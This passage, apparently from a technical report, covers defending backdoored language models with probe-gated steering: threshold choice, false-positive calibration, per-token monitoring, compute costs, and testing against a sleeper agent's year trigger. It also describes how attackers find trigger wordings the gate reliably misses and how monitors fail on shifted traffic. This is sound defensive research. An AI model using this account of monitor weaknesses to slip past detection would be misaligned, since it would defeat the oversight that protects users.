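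The slope equals the ratio of the heights of the triggered and clean score distributions at the threshold, as an appendix published by the US National Academies explains. With K = 100, the gate should therefore flag an input if its score is at least 5.9 times as common among triggered inputs as among clean ones.

Several popular ways of picking a threshold implicitly fix this slope. The Youden index chooses the point where the curve is furthest above the diagonal, which has a slope of 1. In the example, that slope is right only if an attack does as much harm as 588 spoiled answers. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, an article on medical tests, contrasts the Youden index with a threshold chosen by net benefit, whose slope depends on how common the condition is. A cut-off of 0.5 on a logistic probe trained on equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs also gives a slope of 1, provided that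 the probe's outputs are accurate probabilities for that mix. Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score on balanced data, as in CAST, also ignores how rare triggers are.

The default output of such a probe is easy to misread for the same reason. When half the inputs are triggered, an output of 0.95 means the odds are 19 to 1 that an input contains the trigger. When one in 10,000 is triggered, the odds are 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. Subtracting 9.2 from a logistic probe's score z corrects for this. Without that adjustment, a graded gate like the one in DSAS would steer at 95% of full strength on inputs that are almost certainly clean.

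*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare published example of how a company set the threshold. The paper's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the probes that Google put into its products. The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, with a weight of 50 on false positives among ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks. Those weights put the threshold where the slope is 10. In the backdoor example, the same slope would suit an attack that does as much harm as about 59 spoiled answers.

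To see where these slopes fall on an actual curve, suppose that clean scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that triggered scores follow one of the same width around a higher average, δ. A gate with rates of 95% and 1% needs δ = 3.97. Its best threshold is then

t = δ/2 + ln(slope)/δ

| Cost of one attack, in spoiled answers | Best FPR | TPR there | Clean answers spoiled per million requests | Attacks that succeed, out of 100 |
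|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13% | 83% | 65 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.75% | 94% | 375 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 98% | 1,600 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 99.7% | 5,100 | 10 |

Even if one attack does as much harm as 10,000 spoiled answers, a gate with a low threshold spoils a tenth as many answers as always-on steering and stops nearly as many attacks. The earlier break-even of 11,600 applied to a gate with its threshold fixed at a 1% false positive rate. A defender who considers attacks that harmful should lower the threshold before abandoning the gate.

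The best threshold also changes with π. Throughout 2024, a coding assistant with the sleeper agent's backdoor might have received the trigger in 20% of its requests. The slope would then be 0.24/K, so flagging even slightly suspicious requests would be justified if each attack did only modest harm. From 1 January 2025, the earlier threshold would have been best again.

### When detection and steering errors are linked

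These formulas assume that the gate's errors are independent of steering's effects. They use the same d for all clean inputs, flagged or not, and the same a0 and a1 for all triggers, caught or missed. In practice, the errors and effects are probably related, which can help or hurt.

Steering may damage answers to flagged clean inputs more than answers to other clean inputs, because it may remove the feature that the flagged inputs share with the trigger. If steering spoiled 50% of the flagged clean answers in the example instead of 5%, it would spoil about 5,000 answers, and the number of spoiled answers per prevented attack would rise from 6 to 62.

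Triggers that the probe misses may also be less likely to activate the backdoor. A fragment of the trigger could change the hidden state too little to be detected and too little to cause the attack. If missed triggers succeeded only 40% of the time, 11 or 12 attacks would get through in the example. But a trigger that shows up very strongly in the hidden states, though easy to catch, may be too strong for the chosen steering strength to cancel. It is safer to use a formula with a0 measured on the missed triggers and a1 measured on the caught ones, which requires running the whole gated model.

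False positives are also unevenly spread across users. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that warn when an agent is about to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. One text-based detector, included for comparison, had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that used Slack. In the backdoor example, a programmer whose requests all look like triggers would get about 10 spoiled answers in 200 requests, while most users would get none.

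### Why a high AUROC is not enough

The same bell curves turn an AUROC into error rates. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. Then

δ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

FPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(TPR) − δ)

Anthropic's defection probe had an AUROC of 0.993, which gives δ = 1.414 × 2.457 = 3.475. To catch 99% of triggers, the threshold has to be 2.326 standard deviations below the triggered average, or 1.149 above the clean average. About 12.5% of clean inputs score above that threshold.

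| AUROC | FPR when catching 90% | FPR when catching 95% | FPR when catching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 54% | 68% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.993 | 1.4% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |

The better averages in the shared-features experiments were AUROCs of about 0.80. A gate built on a probe with that AUROC would steer more than half of all clean inputs to catch 90% of triggers. The example's gate, which catches 95% of triggers and steers 1% of clean inputs, needs an AUROC of about 0.9975.

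These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, which is least reliable in the upper tail of the clean scores, where a strict threshold lies. Anthropic's probe may do better or worse than the table, and we would need its measured curve to know which.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when its false positive rate has to stay low. Gao combined probes with text-based detectors and set thresholds to keep the false positive rate below a chosen limit. On a test of high-stakes requests, the AUROC was 0.957, but with a limit of 5% the detector caught only 64% of them. Some of the misses came from setting the threshold more strictly than the limit required, since it flagged only 0.7% of the other requests. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks for agents, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 when Gao scored individual attempts. At the 5% limit, which applied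 to groups of ten attempts, it caught none of the 38 groups in which the agent obeyed malicious instructions.

Choosing a probe by AUROC can lead to the wrong choice. When Gao retrained one probe to do well at false positive rates of up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught 81% of cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% limit got worse, so this kind of training doesn't always help. Still, the 10% result shows why a defender should compare candidate probes at the false positive rate the gate will use.

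*PSA*, a post prompted by Anthropic's graphs of its probes, argues that anyone presenting a detector for misaligned behaviour should report its true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It also recommends logarithmic axes for the ROC curve, so that the low false positive rates are visible. Readers could estimate from Anthropic's graphs what share of triggers the probes caught at a 1% false positive rate, but not at 0.1%. If one in 10,000 inputs contains a trigger, even a 0.1% false positive rate produces about ten false alarms for every real trigger.

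### Gates that check every token

Suppose that a gate checks every token as the model writes. If each token of a clean reply has a false positive rate p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 500, this is about 39%. To keep the rate for whole replies at 1%, the gate could flag only one clean token in 50,000. Neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, so their errors are not independent. Gao points out that if we don't know how the errors are related, we can only say that the rate for the whole reply lies between p and n × p, here between 0.1% and 50%.

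The simplest way round this is to set the threshold on whole replies. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a clean reply as a false alarm if any step in it crosses the threshold, and calibrate on that count. One of their two methods takes n clean replies and keeps the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where m is the number of clean replies with at least one alarm and ε is the largest acceptable rate. With 99 clean replies and ε = 5%, four of them may raise an alarm. The relationship between tokens no longer matters, because the highest score in each reply already reflects it.

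This single threshold did about as well as more elaborate statistical tests and raised alarms sooner. But when it monitored a model solving maths problems step by step, it typically flagged a wrong solution only about halfway through. If a gate on a sleeper agent switched on that late, the model would already have written about half of the function without steering.

Smoothing the scores can reduce false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests about weapons of mass destruction. The system averages a probe's output over a sliding window of tokens, so one odd token cannot flag a whole reply. But the average takes several tokens to rise, so a gate that uses it reacts later.

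Long prompts cause the same problem as long replies. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on ordinary coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of the long ones. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long ordinary prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts because the harmless text outweighed them in the average. The probe the team selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It flagged 1.2% of the long ordinary prompts and missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

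A coding assistant often receives whole repositories, so a backdoor defender should calibrate the threshold on prompts as long as the real ones. A threshold that works on short questions may not work on a prompt that contains fifty files.

### Calibrating on clean inputs alone

A defender who has no triggered examples can still control the false positive rate. They score clean prompts that were not used to train the probe, then set the threshold so that only the chosen share of those prompts scores above it. With 10,000 clean prompts and a target of 1%, the gate flags any prompt that scores above the 101st highest clean score.

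The defender can use the damage formula to set a target false positive rate. If the defender will accept one spoiled answer in 10,000 and d is 5%, the rate may be at most 0.0001/0.05 = 0.2%. This doesn't determine the true positive rate, because a gate that flags 0.2% of clean inputs may catch every trigger or none.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that detect malicious instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads. If 1% of this material contained an attack, a probe trained the usual way would flag 315,000 of every million items at its default threshold of 0.5. Adding matched clean examples to the training data reduced this to 74,000. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal material from the applications used in training, the probe trained with matched examples caught a median of 95%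 of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the ordinary probe.

The better-trained probe lost its advantage in applications that neither probe had seen. With the threshold set on each new application's own clean traffic, it caught 74%, while the ordinary probe caught 87%. A text classifier depended even more on where its threshold came from, catching 87% with a threshold set on the new application's traffic and 38% with one carried over from the training applications. Clean traffic from the application where the gate will run is therefore worth collecting, even if the probe was trained elsewhere.

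Clean traffic is also never uniform, and a threshold set on one kind of text can produce more false positives on another. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a study of watermarks that identify AI-written text, found this in its detector, which reads text statistics rather than hidden states but has the same calibration problem. A threshold set on one model's own writing to flag 1% of innocent text flagged 4.7% of human writing and 4.5% of text from a harmlessly fine-tuned version of the model. The remedy was to compute a threshold for each of four sources and use the strictest, which reduced detection modestly. If the backdoor gate's false positive rate were 4.7% instead of 1%, the gate would spoil about 2,350 answers per million requests instead of 500. Separate thresholds for coding, conversation and each major language would limit this, provided that the application can tell which it is handling.

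Triggers hidden in past traffic can also distort the threshold. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, a sample of 10,000 would include one on average. A threshold at the 101st highest score would hardly move, but a defender who allowed no flags in the sample might set the threshold above the trigger's score. Common triggers distort it more. If 20% of the sampled traffic were triggered, as with the coding assistant in 2024, a gate tuned to flag 1% of all traffic could catch at most 5% of the triggers. The defender would see the intended 1% flag rate and might not notice the missed triggers. Mixing traffic from different years and sources, or inspecting the highest-scoring prompts by hand, makes such distortion less likely.

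### How many clean inputs it takes

A probe can have a nonzero false positive rate even if a test finds no false positives. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent clean inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when n is more than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons as a check on complication rates of zero.

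To certify a false positive rate below 1%, the defender needs about 300 clean inputs with no flags, and a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000. Showing that at least half of the gate's flags would be real in the example would take about 32,000. These sample sizes still hold if the defender sets the threshold at the highest clean score in the sample. They don't hold if the defender tries many probes or layers on the same sample and keeps one that happened to raise no flags.

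Gao applies the exact version of this calculation and finds that certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent clean cases. Schirmer and colleagues' formula needs 19 because it guarantees the limit only on average over possible calibration samples, so any one sample may still give a threshold that is too low. Gao's threshold remains stricter than a plain 5% cutoff even with more data. For 372 clean cases and a 5% limit, Gao's method uses the 12th highest score as the threshold, while counting off the top 5% would give the 18th or 19th. On one set of browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent clean cases, too few for even a 10% limit, so the method set no threshold.

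The count must include only independent cases. Five hundred tokens from one reply are closer to one case than to 500, and a thousand prompts built from ten templates are closer to ten cases than to a thousand.

The new inputs must also resemble the old ones. The probe in *MIRAGE* (2026), which responds to encoded text in agents' replies, raised no false alarms on 1,489 harmless replies from four models. By the rule of three, the false positive rate on such replies is below about 0.2% overall, or below 0.8% for each model if the replies were evenly divided. On 46 harmless scenarios about encoding, such as explaining how Base64 works, the probe raised no alarms on one model but flagged 18.8% on another. Both results can be correct because the first set contained little that looked like the target.

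Gao's own thresholds failed in a similar way. On AgentDojo, the probe's threshold was set to limit false alarms to 10%, but it produced 18.7% on the test tasks. A rate that high would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same population. A backdoor defender should treat a certified rate as valid only for the traffic used to calibrate it and keep counting the gate's flags afterward, because a jump in flags is the easiest way to notice that the traffic has changed or a trigger has become common.

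### Attackers who can try again

An average miss rate applies to triggers drawn at random, but someone who knows the trigger can choose how to use it and try more than once.

In the example, a triggered request succeeds 14% of the time. If an attacker sends ten differently worded requests and the outcomes are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8575¹⁰, or about 79%. Always-on steering lowers the success rate per request to 10%, but the chance of at least one success in ten is still 65%. Against this attacker, reducing a1 matters as much as the threshold does.

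The attacker also need not make attempts at random. If they find one wording that the gate reliably misses, they can use it every time and succeed on 95% of requests. With a copy of the model and the probe, they could search for such a wording on their own machine, without the defender seeing the attempts.

Tests of Anthropic's safeguards show that the rate of weaknesses per request is a poor guide to how long an attacker needs to find one. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for ways around one version of the system. The testers sent 569,000 requests and found five serious weaknesses, fewer than one per 100,000 requests, and the average time to find a weakness was 33 hours. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found methods that worked across the whole set of forbidden questions, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. The later version, which added probes,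 held out better, and no tester found such a method in 1,700 hours of testing.

How much this matters depends on who uses the trigger. A user who wants a backdoored chatbot to answer harmful requests can keep retrying. Someone who plants a triggering comment in a public code repository may get one chance with each programmer who opens it, though many may open it. If the trigger is a date, nobody chooses the wording, so the average rates are a fair guide.

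An attacker who retries through the defender's own service leaves traces. A gate that catches 95% of attempts would miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 times, so the attacker will almost certainly be flagged. If the gate's false positive rate is 1%, a clean user would rarely be flagged three times in a row by chance. The defender can therefore treat repeated flags from one account as stronger evidence than a single flag, and refuse further requests or have a person review them. The threshold for a single request can then stay high enough to protect ordinary users from needless steering. A clean user who keeps asking about a subject close to the trigger will also collect flags, so a person should read the requests before the defender blocks the account.

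## Counting the cost of running the gate

A gate adds arithmetic for each token and sometimes requires extra passes through the model. It also takes memory, can delay the answer, and needs people to build and maintain it. For most gates, the arithmetic is the smallest of these burdens.

### Arithmetic and memory

A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process each token. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule, which leaves out a smaller term that grows with the length of the text. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 8 billion multiplications per token. The table compares this model with several detectors for a hidden size of 4,096, with memory calculated at two bytes per number.

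| Detector | Multiplications per token read | Share of the model's own | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00005% | 8 KB |
| Ten selected SAE features | 40,960 | 0.0005% | 82 KB |
| Linear probe on all 32 layers | 131,072 | 0.0016% | 262 KB |
| Full SAE encoder with 65,536 features | 268 million | 3.4% | 537 MB |
| Second model of the same size | 8 billion | 100% | 16 GB |

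The SAE's activation rule determines whether a builder can compute ten features without computing the rest. Under some rules, each feature is active when its value exceeds its own cut-off, so the builder can skip the other 65,526. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest values, and finding them requires computing all 65,536.

The all-layer probe takes little computation but is poorly suited to a gate. It did best in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, missing about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse. If steering starts at layer 15, a gate can use only the first 14 layers unless the model repeats part of the pass.

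The steering itself takes 4,096 additions per token at each steered layer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) puts the overhead at about 0.00003% for Llama 2 7B. Steering the same model with a 100-token instruction in the prompt adds an estimated 0.41% to the computation for each token it writes, because the model keeps attending to the instruction.

### Why measured delays are larger

Measured slowdowns can be much larger than these multiplication counts suggest. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) timed steering in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps. Adding a plain vector barely changed generation time, but steering through SAEs took 5% to 51% longer than normal generation. The slowest case used SAEs at four layers of a model with about 7 billion parameters, where the multiplication count implied an increase of less than 8%.

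Adding even a plain steering vector can slow down an ordinary model. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), generation on one H100 GPU took about 15 milliseconds per token with activation steering, compared with 10 without it, and the gap widened when the GPU handled more requests at once. A few thousand additions can't account for 5 milliseconds on a chip that performs trillions of operations a second, so most of the delay probably came from the software that interrupts the model to make the change.

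That paper's own method edits the stored attention data for the prompt once and does not steer the rest of the output. Generation took about as long as it did without steering. A gate could make the same edit after flagging a prompt, although nobody appears to have tried this against a backdoor.

### Steering some requests in a batch

Companies usually serve models through an inference engine, software that processes many requests together to keep the GPU busy. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source engine, does not let users read or change hidden states (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*), so a gate needs a plug-in.

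Batching complicates the gate because one pass may contain 2,000 tokens from one user's prompt and a single new token for each of 30 other users. Always-on steering can add the vector to every row of hidden states, but a gate has to find the rows that belong to flagged requests. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the engine's records of where each request's tokens begin to steer only the rows for the selected requests.

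A builder can also give each token its own value of g and multiply the steering vector by it before adding. Setting g to 1 for flagged requests and 0 for the rest steers only the flagged requests. The GPU adds zero a few times needlessly, but it performs the same operations whichever requests the gate flags.

That regularity helps because engines speed up generation by recording a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replaying it. Ordinary hooks, which call extra code in the middle of a pass, don't run inside the graph. Version 1 of Ko and colleagues' plug-in builds the reading and steering into the graph by default, and they describe the remaining slowdown as small.

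*vLLM-Lens* ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM in a test that copied out every token's hidden state at one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. Some of the slowdown came from moving and compressing the states, which a gate could avoid by computing its score on the GPU. Steering code written for research is often much slower. In the same test, *vLLM-Lens* was about eight times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library, so a prototype's timings are a poor guide to the speed of a deployed gate.

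Both plug-ins let each request carry its own steering settings, but Ko and colleagues' plug-in reads the model's state and steers it in separate components. With the plug-in unchanged, a builder could generate one token of the answer, score the prompt from the captured state, and resend the request with steering on if the gate fires. The model would then process the whole prompt twice for each flagged request. To avoid this, the builder would have to write a component that reads and steers in the same pass.

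### Repeating part of the pass

As explained earlier, a gate that reads a later layer than the one it steers has to repeat some layers for each flagged prompt.

Take a model with 32 layers that steers the output of layer 10 and checks at layer 16. A flagged prompt repeats layers 11 to 16, which is 6/32, or about 19%, of prompt processing. If the gate flags 2% of prompts, the average extra cost is

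0.02 × 6/32 = 0.375%

or about 0.4% of prompt processing. An all-layer probe would make the model repeat layers 11 to 32, which is 69% of the work for a flagged prompt and 1.4% on average.

Users wait longer only when the probe flags their prompt. If a prompt normally takes half a second to process, repeating the six layers adds about a tenth of a second.

The server also has to keep the layer-10 hidden states until the gate decides. They take 8 KB per token, or about 16 MB for a 2,000-token prompt. Llama 3.1 8B already stores about 16 times as much attention data for the same tokens, so this rarely matters. A bigger obstacle is that inference engines normally run complete passes. A builder who can't make the engine restart at layer 11 has to reprocess the full prompt, which adds 2% overhead on average instead of 0.4%.

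### Prompts the server has already processed

A coding assistant may send the same instructions and files with every request. With prefix caching, the server keeps the attention keys and values that the model computed for them, so it doesn't have to process them again. According to a forum answer in *Customize prefix caching*, vLLM's version works from token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens.

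Cached tokens produce no new hidden states, so a probe can't read them. The model must still process the last token of the prompt to start its answer, so a probe on that token works as before. But a probe that keeps the highest score over the whole prompt would miss a trigger in a file the server had already cached.

The remedy is to store the probe's running result with the cached text. For the highest score, this is one number. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens but use an exponential moving average when it runs, because that needs one stored number instead of a list of recent scores. The attention probes that Kramár and colleagues tested weight some tokens more than others, and might seem to need every earlier token again. They show that this is unnecessary. For each of the probe's attention heads, two running sums are enough:

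N(t) = N(t−1) + e^s(t) × v(t)

D(t) = D(t−1) + e^s(t)

Here v(t) is the token's score, s(t) sets its weight, and the probe's output is N/D. If the first token has a weight of 1 and a score of 1, the sums N and D are both 1. If the next has a weight of 3 and a score of 5, N becomes 16, D becomes 4, and the output is 4.

Steering causes a different problem, because it changes the keys and values but not the token IDs. If the server steers a flagged prompt and caches the result, a clean request that begins with the same instructions could reuse the steered keys and values. CAST avoids this for the prompt by adding its vector only in later passes. But the steered answer becomes part of the prompt in the next turn, and its cached data still reflects the steering. The server can discard that data or keep it separate from other requests, though it then has to process some flagged conversations again.

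### Detectors that run the model again

Many backdoor detectors repeat predictions, which takes far more computation than reading a hidden state. In *STAR*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) timed three of these detectors on GSM8K maths problems.

| Detector | What it repeats | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | One pass over the finished reasoning, without the prompt | 0.21 s | 0.43 s |
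| Chain-of-Scrutiny | A new piece of reasoning, checked for consistency | 1.15 s | 1.65 s |
| ONION | A fluency score for each version of the text with a word removed | 8.95 s | 45.03 s |

ONION is slow on long prompts because doubling the number of words doubles both the number of passes and the length of each pass. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, it took only 0.69 seconds with the 8B model. STAR used 3.05 trillion operations on the maths problems, about as many as an 8-billion-parameter model needs for 190 tokens. A linear probe reading all 190 tokens would use about 1.6 million operations.

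The attacks in this test put malicious reasoning into the prompt and left the weights unchanged, so the detection results may not apply to a planted backdoor, though the timings are still a useful guide. STAR also can run only after the model has written its reasoning, so steering that reasoning would mean generating it again.

*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two more detectors of this kind. RAP inserts an extra token and measures how much the prediction changes, so it needs two predictions per input. BDMMT compares predictions from several altered copies of the model. The matched reference model described earlier needs a second full pass over the prompt, and functional attribution takes seconds per input.

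A defender can reserve these methods for inputs that a probe has flagged. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 that catches 99% of triggers also flags 12.5% of clean inputs, which is too many to steer. If a reference model checks only the flagged prompts, it adds about 12.5% to prompt processing instead of 100%. It still occupies 16 GB of memory, even if the server rarely uses it.

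### What deployed probes cost

The best published figures for added compute come from systems that detect harmful requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system, which used separate models to read the text, increased compute by 23.7%, while the new one adds about 1%.

In an intermediate design by Cunningham and colleagues, a small text model screened every exchange and a larger one checked the roughly 10% of traffic that the small one flagged. The small model used about 77% of the compute because it ran on all traffic. Replacing it with a linear probe, which passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger model, cut total compute by a factor of eight. These figures come from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran alongside the service.

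Kramár and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Gemini, estimating that monitoring every request with a comparably capable model could double the cost. Their probes performed about as well as a language model at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost. Using a probe and sending the 8% of requests it was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

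Neither system steers the model, so neither overhead includes changing hidden states in a batch of many requests. Both companies were also protecting much larger models, which makes the overhead of a separate classifier look relatively small. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a 4-billion-parameter text classifier would add 50% to the computation, and a 1-billion-parameter one would add 12.5%.

Those may be larger than necessary. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the protected model's size. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that size would have 160 million parameters.

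| Defence for an 8-billion-parameter model | Extra arithmetic | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on steering at one layer | 0.00003% | 8 KB |
| Gated steering, with the check first | 0.0001% | 16 KB |
| Gated steering, with six layers repeated for 2% of prompts | 0.4% of prompt processing | 8 KB per prompt token, held briefly |
| Text classifier with 160 million parameters | 2% | 320 MB |
| Text classifier with 1 billion parameters | 12.5% | 2 GB |

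The classifier rows are calculated as if the classifier reads each token once. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a monitor rereads the conversation at every message, its compute grows with the square of the number of messages. In a conversation of 20 messages with 500 tokens each, it reads 105,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Caching can reduce the compute. A probe avoids the problem because the protected model has already processed the tokens.

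The gate uses slightly more compute than always-on steering, so saving compute is not a reason to add one. Its advantage over a text classifier also depends on the plug-in that reads hidden states. If the plug-in slows every request by 20%, as in the *vLLM-Lens* test, the gate adds more time than the arithmetic of a 1-billion-parameter classifier would.

A defender whose plug-in is slow could use two servers. A small text classifier would send suspicious requests to a copy of the model that is always steered, and the main server would handle the rest at full speed. This would also remove the batching and caching problems, but it needs a second copy of the model in memory and a classifier that can recognise the trigger from text.

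### Rebuilding after a model update

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) divides the work of steering into training, set-up for each new concept, and work per token. Fixed vectors need almost no work per token, but they have to be computed in advance for every concept and again whenever the model changes. Fine-tuning shifts the hidden states, so the old probe may give wrong scores and the old vector may push in the wrong direction. For this reason, Ko and colleagues' configuration files, which list the layers to read and the vector to add, are specific to one model.

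Fitting a new probe takes little time. Lee and colleagues say that most of their CAST experiments take less than an hour to repeat, mostly spent searching for the layer and threshold. Finding a good steering strength can take longer because the model has to write answers at each setting. Testing ten strengths at five layers on 400 prompts requires 20,000 answers. A linear probe that reads every token of a million requests adds only about half the arithmetic of one ordinary request. For a small service with frequent updates, retuning will use far more compute than running the gate.

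Storage depends on how many layers the probe reads. When the probe uses one layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the hidden states to disk so that researchers can try new probe designs without running the model again. Saving one layer for 10 million training tokens takes about 82 GB, and saving all 32 would take 2.6 TB. Cunningham and colleagues recompute the states for their all-layer probes instead of saving them. Any saved states become obsolete when the model is updated.

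Long prompts raise the training cost further. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens, the cost rose 22-fold because the hidden states didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. Better-designed probes trained only on short prompts did nearly as well. A defender whose users send whole repositories can therefore retrain affordably on short prompts, but still needs long ones to set the threshold.

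An update can also weaken or remove the backdoor, as fine-tuning did in several experiments described earlier. A defender who knows the trigger should test the updated model without the gate before rebuilding anything.

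## Testing the gated model and finding how it fails

If a gated model still uploads a credentials file, the probe may have missed the trigger or the steering may have failed. The overall attack success rate doesn't show which. A drop in accuracy on ordinary prompts is also ambiguous, because the gate may fire too often or the steering may do too much damage each time. To find the cause in either case, the defender has to run several versions of the model on the same prompts.

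### Five versions of the same model

The test needs triggered and clean prompts that the defender did not use to train the probe, find the steering direction or set the threshold. The defender compares these versions on them:

- the model with no defence
- always-on steering
- the real gate
- a perfect gate, which looks up the correct label of each test prompt and steers only the triggered ones
- a random gate, which steers as many prompts as the real gate but picks them by chance

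The table applies this to the gate from the threshold section, which catches 95% of triggers and flags 1% of clean inputs. As before, steering cuts the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 10% and spoils the answers to 5% of the clean prompts it is applied to. Half the test set is triggered and half is clean, so the real gate fires on 48% of prompts, and the random gate must too.

| Version | Attacks that succeed | Clean answers spoiled |
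|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 0% |
| Always-on steering | 10% | 5% |
| Real gate | 14.3% | 0.05% |
| Perfect gate | 10% | 0% |
| Random gate | 54.2% | 2.4% |

The perfect gate never misses a trigger, so its 10% rate comes entirely from cases where steering failed. The real gate's rate is 4.3 points higher because the probe missed some triggers. If the perfect gate's rate is too high, the defender needs better steering, because a better probe can't lower the rate below 10%.

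The random gate is a baseline for testing whether the probe contributes anything. Any gate that steers fewer prompts than always-on steering will do less damage to clean answers, even if it picks those prompts at random. The probe gate is therefore useful only if it also stops more attacks than the random gate.

If the gate decides once per prompt, the defender can generate one steered and one unsteered answer to each prompt and record the probe's score. The defender can then test any threshold without generating more answers, by choosing the steered answer when the score is above the threshold and the unsteered one otherwise. A gate that checks every token needs a new run for each threshold, because it may steer only part of an answer. The finished system also needs a live run, since choosing between saved answers won't reveal faults such as steering the wrong request in a batch.

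The test set should contain many triggered prompts. This gate would miss about five out of 100, too few to learn what the missed prompts have in common. It would miss about 50 out of 1,000.

Two further controls check the steering itself. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a backdoor, so Kim and colleagues compared their interventions on the model's refusal direction with three random controls, each of which removed the same amount from the hidden state along an unrelated direction. The second control applies to steering that replaces the hidden state with an SAE's reconstruction, because a poor reconstruction can disrupt the backdoor by itself. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted a feature's removal as a success only if the backdoor still worked at least half the time after the reconstruction alone.

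### Measuring what the model writes instead

The attack success rate doesn't measure whether the user got a good answer. The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reports a replication of one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, in which the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model reply with a fixed refusal. Subtracting the attention-head vector again seemed to work well, lowering the success rate by 95% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 75% on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

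The researcher then had a language model sort every answer into good, strange, wrong or refused. At the layer that had looked best for Llama, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The original test had counted all of these as cured because their wording differed slightly from the planted sentence.

A fairer measure compares good answers with the number that the model gives when the trigger is absent:

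behavioural ASR = 1 − (good answers with the defence) / (good answers without the trigger)

Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts after steering at its best layer, compared with 65.6% of ordinary prompts, so the behavioural rate was 1 − 30.5/65.6 = 54%. By this measure, steering reduced the attack by 46% on Llama and 28% on Qwen. Using this measure also changed the choice of layer. Steering Llama at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as steering at layer 20, although layer 20 had the lower attack success rate.

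A defender should therefore count good answers in all five versions. An automatic judge makes this practical, but its labels need checking. The researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on 24. A second look at those 24 found that the judge had been wrong on 13 and the researcher on 11. For a backdoor like the sleeper agent's, the defender would also have to run the code and inspect it for the planted flaw, because a function can work correctly and still be open to attack.

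### Clean prompts that resemble the trigger

A clean test set drawn at random from past traffic will contain few near-misses, so the defender has to add them and report results for each kind separately. Here is an invented result for a sleeper-agent gate with a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Kind of clean prompt | Prompts | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions without a date | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
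| Coding requests without a date | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Coding requests with another year | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| Questions about events in 2024, without code | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All clean prompts | 10,000 | 79 | 0.79% |

The gate meets its target on average, but it steers 40% of questions about events in 2024. That 40%, with the kind of prompt it came from, is a better figure to report than the average, because adding more general questions to the test would lower the average without improving the gate.

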